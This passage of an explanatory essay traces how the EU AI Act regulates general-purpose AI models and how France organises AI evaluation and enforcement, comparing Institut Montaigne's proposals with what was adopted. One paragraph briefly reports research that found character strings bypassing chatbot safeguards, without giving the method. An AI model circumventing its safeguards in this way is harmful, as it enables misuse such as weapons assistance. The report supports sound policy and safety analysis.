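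Developers in this upper tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and cyberattack.

Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, which is an advantage of the threshold. Rignell's tests would have measured abilities more directly, but only once a model existed, and according to the April note, AI systems quickly outgrow most benchmarks. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to ability. According to the January 2024 note, some new skills had emerged between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, and the EU threshold then corresponded to the two or three best models. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold.

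The code of practice came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, one of the *Le Monde* signatories, chaired one of the groups that drafted it. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral and Aleph Alpha may not have changed their minds about the law, since its duties were coming whether they signed or not.

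Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines have the same general ceiling as those for breaches of the high-risk rules. The duties had applied for a year before the Commission could fine developers. The non-paper had also proposed a period without penalties, but with no end date and no guarantee that fines would follow. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

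### One model in a parcel-sorting system

The January 2024 note mentions in passing that a company could build GPT-4 into a system that sorts parcels by address. Suppose a software company does this and sells the system to a delivery firm. Parcel sorting is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the three sets of rules differ mainly in what they require of OpenAI:

| Rules | OpenAI, which develops GPT-4 | Software company, which builds the sorter | Delivery firm, which uses it |
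|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | No duties for the model | No product requirements | No specific duties |
| Non-paper | A model card, with no fines at first | No product requirements | No specific duties |
| Final Act | The four basic duties and those for systemic risk | No product requirements, but measures to help staff understand AI | Measures to help staff understand AI |

The last row assumes that GPT-4 is above the threshold, as the note's description of the leading models implies. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the 2027 deadline would apply. Under Rignell's second condition, OpenAI would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, even if every customer used the model only for a low-risk task such as sorting parcels. The final Act imposes lighter requirements on the largest models than he recommended, but it covers many more models.

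If the software company adapts its product to rate the performance of warehouse workers, this is a high-risk use under all three approaches, and the company has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. To do so, it needs to know where GPT-4 tends to fail. The 2021 proposal gave it no clear right to get that information from OpenAI. The non-paper would have given it a model card. The final Act requires OpenAI to provide the information, and OpenAI can be fined if it doesn't.

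If the software company also trained GPT-4 further on its own data, it would not normally become responsible for the whole model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

### Does the risk come from the model or its use?

A formula in the January 2024 note helps to separate the two. Engineers in industries such as car making and aerospace rank possible failures by multiplying three scores:

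criticality = frequency × severity × difficulty of detection

In a made-up example, two products built on the same model are scored from 1 to 10 on how often they make errors, how severe the errors are and how hard they are to detect, and the three scores are multiplied. A parcel sorter sometimes invents a missing part of an address (frequency 4), which delays a parcel (severity 2), and staff soon notice (detection 2), so its score is 16. A medical assistant invents facts just as often, but an error could kill a patient (severity 9) and is harder to spot (detection 6), so its score is 216. The three governments had a point, because the whole difference comes from how the model is used. But if both companies switch to a model that invents facts half as often, both scores fall by half, so improving a model can also make every product built on it safer.

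In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. Suppose that two models each fail to answer 500 questions correctly. If one guesses on half of them and the other on a tenth, the first gives 250 wrong answers and the second gives 50. Both decline to answer the rest.

A product can inherit this tendency from its model, though its maker can limit the damage. The parcel sorter could check every address against a postal database and send doubtful cases to a clerk. The firm's results therefore cannot predict a particular product's error rate, but they suggest that a company's choice of model can matter a great deal even before it starts designing the product.

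These results support giving product makers reliable information about models, but they do not settle whether the law must compel developers to provide it. Artificial Analysis published them without help from the AI Act. Outsiders can test how often a model guesses, but they cannot easily find out what data a developer used or how well it protects the model from theft. The results also do little to support the 10^25 threshold, since regulators cannot tell from a high computing total whether a model will guess or admit ignorance.

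Deliberate misuse is the stronger reason to regulate the largest models. The January 2024 note describes July 2023 research by Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, which found strings of characters that bypassed the safeguards of almost all the leading chatbots. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon will ignore any requirement to carry out a conformity assessment. If that person uses ChatGPT, rules for applications can still apply to OpenAI as the maker of the chatbot. If the person downloads an open model and runs it privately, there is no commercial product to regulate, and the developer can no longer withdraw the copy. The developer's best chance to prevent the harm is to test the model before releasing it, so a law limited to applications would leave a gap.

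## Who should test AI systems and enforce the rules in France

Rignell wanted France to have a public body able to examine AI systems itself, because requiring companies to test their models achieves little if nobody outside the company can check the tests. In April 2023 he set out three tasks for a future French AI regulator, and in January 2024 he proposed a way to build one. France has since created an institute that evaluates AI, but the government plans to divide enforcement of the AI Act among seventeen existing authorities.

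### How conformity assessment works

Much of the regulator's work would concern conformity assessment, the pre-sale check on high-risk systems. An annex to *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), the French edition of Institut Montaigne's April 2023 note, describes two routes. Most providers of systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment tools, check their own products and may hire an auditor to help. An outside body must do the check when AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval. An outside body must also check remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches station camera footage for a face, if the provider has not applied the official standards.

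For the face-search software, the outside route works like this:

1. The state appoints a notifying authority to approve inspectors. For protective equipment at work, the French labour ministry already does this.
2. The authority approves testing laboratories, audit firms or specialised start-ups, which become "notified bodies".
3. A notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements.
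4. The provider signs the EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
5. Once the system is on the market, the provider monitors it, and the notified body returns for periodic audits.

A delay at any step holds up the next. Until official standards or equivalent specifications exist, the provider of the face-search software needs a notified body, which in turn needs a notifying authority. The Sénat records that the Commission cited delays in appointing national authorities and inspection bodies among its reasons for the Digital Omnibus.

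### Three tasks for a future regulator

Rignell's eighth recommendation was a trial run of the audit process before the Act applied, with no fines or bad publicity for the companies that took part. Auditors could then be uncompromising, and companies would learn what they had to fix. He thought France needed the practice. Some AI systems keep learning after they go on sale, so auditors have to check them almost continuously, and neither auditors nor companies had standard methods for this. American technology companies had run most earlier trials; Meta, for example, ran the Open Loop project in Estonia.

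Some of the institute's members stood to gain from a market in AI audits. Rignell names Mazars and PwC as firms that would have to learn to do the audits, and both are on the note's list of institute members. He also consulted a Mazars executive. This conflict of interest is no reason to reject a trial, which could have exposed weak auditors as well as weak products, but it makes supervising the auditors more important. Rignell gave that job to the regulator and warned that it would need substantial state funding and highly skilled recruits.

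The ninth recommendation was a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision before placing it on the market. The regulator would run it with the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national testing laboratory, which already had a facility for evaluating AI. Spain had opened a pilot sandbox in June 2022, but Rignell found that it had few technical resources. He wanted companies to be able to run real tests in the French sandbox as well as get advice. The recommendation's title says the tests would be "without legal consequence", but its text says only that the consequences would be limited.

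Under the final Act, a company that joins a regulatory sandbox agrees a plan with the authority, tests its system and receives a report that it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act. It remains liable for any harm its testing causes to others.

Rignell's tenth recommendation was a reference database of AI failures, modelled on incident reporting in civil aviation. Aviation workers must report some types of incident in a common format and can report others voluntarily. Serious cases require a full analysis, with the first findings due within 30 days. A similar database might have warned other makers of cancer-detection software about the ruler in the photographs. Companies have reasons to hide such errors from competitors, so Rignell suggested protecting their trade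 secrets, agreeing common reporting standards or making some disclosures compulsory. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but these reports will help other developers only if somebody publishes the lessons.

### Evaluation with or without binding rules

By January 2024, Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced bodies to evaluate advanced AI, and Institut Montaigne thought France was late. Rignell argued that such evaluation is useful whatever a country thinks of regulation. In a country without strict rules, it is a minimum safety net, because the government can step in if it discovers an unacceptable danger. Regulators can also use it to follow changes in the technology and keep existing rules up to date.

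He also hoped that evaluation would slow the race between developers, none of whom wants to be the first to spend months on safety tests. If several governments test the leading models before release, developers have more reason to be careful, and a government that finds a serious risk can put more international pressure on the developer.

The note compares four approaches. Britain had no AI law and left regulation to existing authorities, but its new AI Safety Institute tested the most advanced models for threats to national security. The United States put its institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report on their safety work. The EU chose binding rules, with a threshold ten times lower. China regulated companies that offer chatbots to the public, mainly to control content, and gave the developers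 of the underlying models more freedom. From October 2023 it also required committees to review AI research in ethically sensitive fields.

Later events in the United States support Rignell's view that evaluation can survive without rules. President Trump revoked the reporting requirement in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. However, an evaluator without legal powers offers weak protection. In November 2023, eight companies, including Mistral, voluntarily agreed to let ten countries test their models before release. An evaluator that relies on this agreement can warn the public about a dangerous model but cannot keep it off the market.

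### From an evaluation centre to an independent authority

Creating an authority takes an act of Parliament, so Rignell proposed to start with an evaluation centre. France could assemble it from existing bodies in the first half of 2024, before hosting the next global AI summit. Institut Montaigne gives the centre three missions:

1. **Evaluate the most advanced models.** The centre would use the access that companies had promised in November 2023, exchange results with foreign institutes and inform the French intelligence services. Researchers from public institutes such as Inria would help.
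2. **Coordinate French work on standards.** Rignell expected most of the drafting of the European standards to take place in 2024.
3. **Help companies comply.** The centre would run a sandbox, develop testing tools and direct companies to reliable auditors, perhaps with a quality label. It would also bear the cost of compliance for French AI companies.

LNE could host the centre, since it already had about fifteen people evaluating AI. Rignell wanted at least ten full-time staff for the sandbox and forty to fifty for evaluation. Funding was the larger problem. LNE's budget was €12 million in 2023, and NIST's was more than ten times as large relative to GDP. Britain had promised its institute £100 million a year.

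Parliament would later turn the centre into an independent administrative authority, a type of French public body that takes no orders from ministers. It would keep the three missions and also become a regulator, supervising general-purpose systems directly and helping other regulators with specialised ones. Rignell considered independence imperative because governments also want to lead in AI, and may play down the risks or cut the evaluation budget when safety slows development. The French government had given some grounds for this concern two months earlier, when it opposed binding rules for model developers such as Mistral.

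Rignell's example was nuclear safety, where France had a regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate institute for research and expertise with €288 million. He acknowledged that the comparison was limited, because France had no comparable industrial infrastructure for AI. In January 2025 France merged the two nuclear bodies, which brought the example closer to his plan to put experts and regulators in one organisation.

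Rignell wanted the help with compliance to give French companies a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones. But an authority that had guided a French developer through the rules might later have to decide whether to penalise that developer, and foreign competitors would have reason to doubt that the authority treated everyone alike.

### The case for other arrangements

France could instead extend the role of its data protection authority, the CNIL. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, recommended this in 2022. The CNIL is already independent and can investigate and fine companies. Many high-risk systems process personal data, so one inspection could often cover both the AI Act and data protection law, at less cost than with a new authority. Its data protection expertise is less suited to general-purpose models, because it does not help much in judging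 whether a model could assist a cyberattack. *Our AI* (2024), by the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission, recommends adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate, revising the membership of its board and increasing its resources.

Dividing the work by sector would draw on knowledge that AI specialists lack, such as a banking supervisor's understanding of how lenders assess borrowers. Companies could keep the regulator they are used to, and the state would not have to pay for a new body. But every authority would need some staff who understand AI, and a product used in several sectors might have several supervisors. Some authorities would also be less independent than others. The CNIL takes no instructions from ministers, whereas the DGCCRF, which handles consumer protection and fraud, is part of the economy ministry, which also promotes French AI companies.

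Having the EU's AI Office test the largest models avoids a lot of duplication. If all 27 member states hired the forty evaluators that Rignell wanted for France, over a thousand people would be testing the same few models. A European team can pool scarce specialists and is less attached to any national champion, although the Commission also wants European AI companies to succeed. Some testing at EU level has apparently begun. Levy (2026) reported in September that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*).

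The AI Office is less suited to checking the recruitment tools of thousands of French employers. National security also remains the responsibility of member states, so French intelligence services would probably want their own evaluators.

The final Act gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can also supervise systems such as ChatGPT, where the same company developed both the system and the underlying model. The authority Rignell proposed would therefore have had few of the leading general-purpose systems to supervise directly.

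### What France has done

In March 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Commission concluded that France could be a pioneer in evaluating AI if it organised its network of evaluators and market surveillance authorities. The panel's most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

On 31 January 2025, a week before the Paris AI summit, the government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Its mission is to bring together existing national bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The members are LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

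Indiplomacy reports that INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister. The institute works on national security risks, the performance and reliability of models, and support for regulation. It is not a separate legal entity and cannot fine companies or order them to hand over models. It therefore resembles Rignell's centre more than his authority, and it lacks the independence he wanted. Britain set up its institute more than a year before INESIA, although a government dossier, the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), calls INESIA a first in Europe.

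The national institute took time to produce results, publishing its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria had announced a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI safety and reliability in September.

The government published its draft plan for enforcing the Act in September 2025. The plan would create no new authority, and *EU AI Act Implementation* counts seventeen existing ones. The CNIL would supervise 15 kinds of AI use, the DGCCRF 14 and the media regulator Arcom 7. The table by DGCCRF and DGE (2025) assigns recruitment software to the CNIL, vocational training to the DGCCRF, and AI in financial services to the banking and insurance supervisor. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, would represent France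 on the European AI Board, according to Goodwin (2025).

The plan's main risk is overlap, because the DGCCRF and Arcom would share nearly all their areas with at least one other authority. ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical support to all seventeen authorities to limit costs and competition for scarce specialists. This partly meets Rignell's demand for common expertise without a new regulator.

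The plan needs Parliament's approval, and France missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. The government listed them in a draft bill that autumn but removed them before submitting it. In mid-2026, a compliance guide by Agent Liability still described the designation as incomplete, and no official designation is known to have followed. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, France has named three bodies to protect fundamental rights under the Act: the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman. They can ask for documents about high-risk systems, but this role does not let them enforce the Act generally.

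| Rignell's proposal | Status | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run of audits | Not adopted | No national trial is known |
| Sandbox run by the regulator with LNE | Partly adopted | The Act requires a sandbox, but France has yet to designate its authorities |
| Database of AI failures | Not adopted | Providers must report serious incidents, but no French reference database is known |
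| National evaluation centre | Adopted | INESIA, launched about seven months after his target date |
| Coordination of standards and help for companies | Not adopted | Neither is among INESIA's main tasks |
| Technical help for other regulators | Partly adopted | ANSSI and PEReN would provide it under the draft plan |
| Independent authority created by law | Not adopted | The draft plan relies on existing authorities |

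The similarities do not show that Institut Montaigne influenced the government. LNE, ANSSI and Inria were obvious members for any French evaluation body, and Britain and the United States had already provided the model. For both notes, however, Rignell consulted Guillaume Avrin, the government's national AI coordinator, and Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the institute's group on algorithmic bias. By the time of the second note, Bouverot was also co-chair of the government's AI Commission. His ideas could have reached the government through them, but no known document traces INESIA to his notes.
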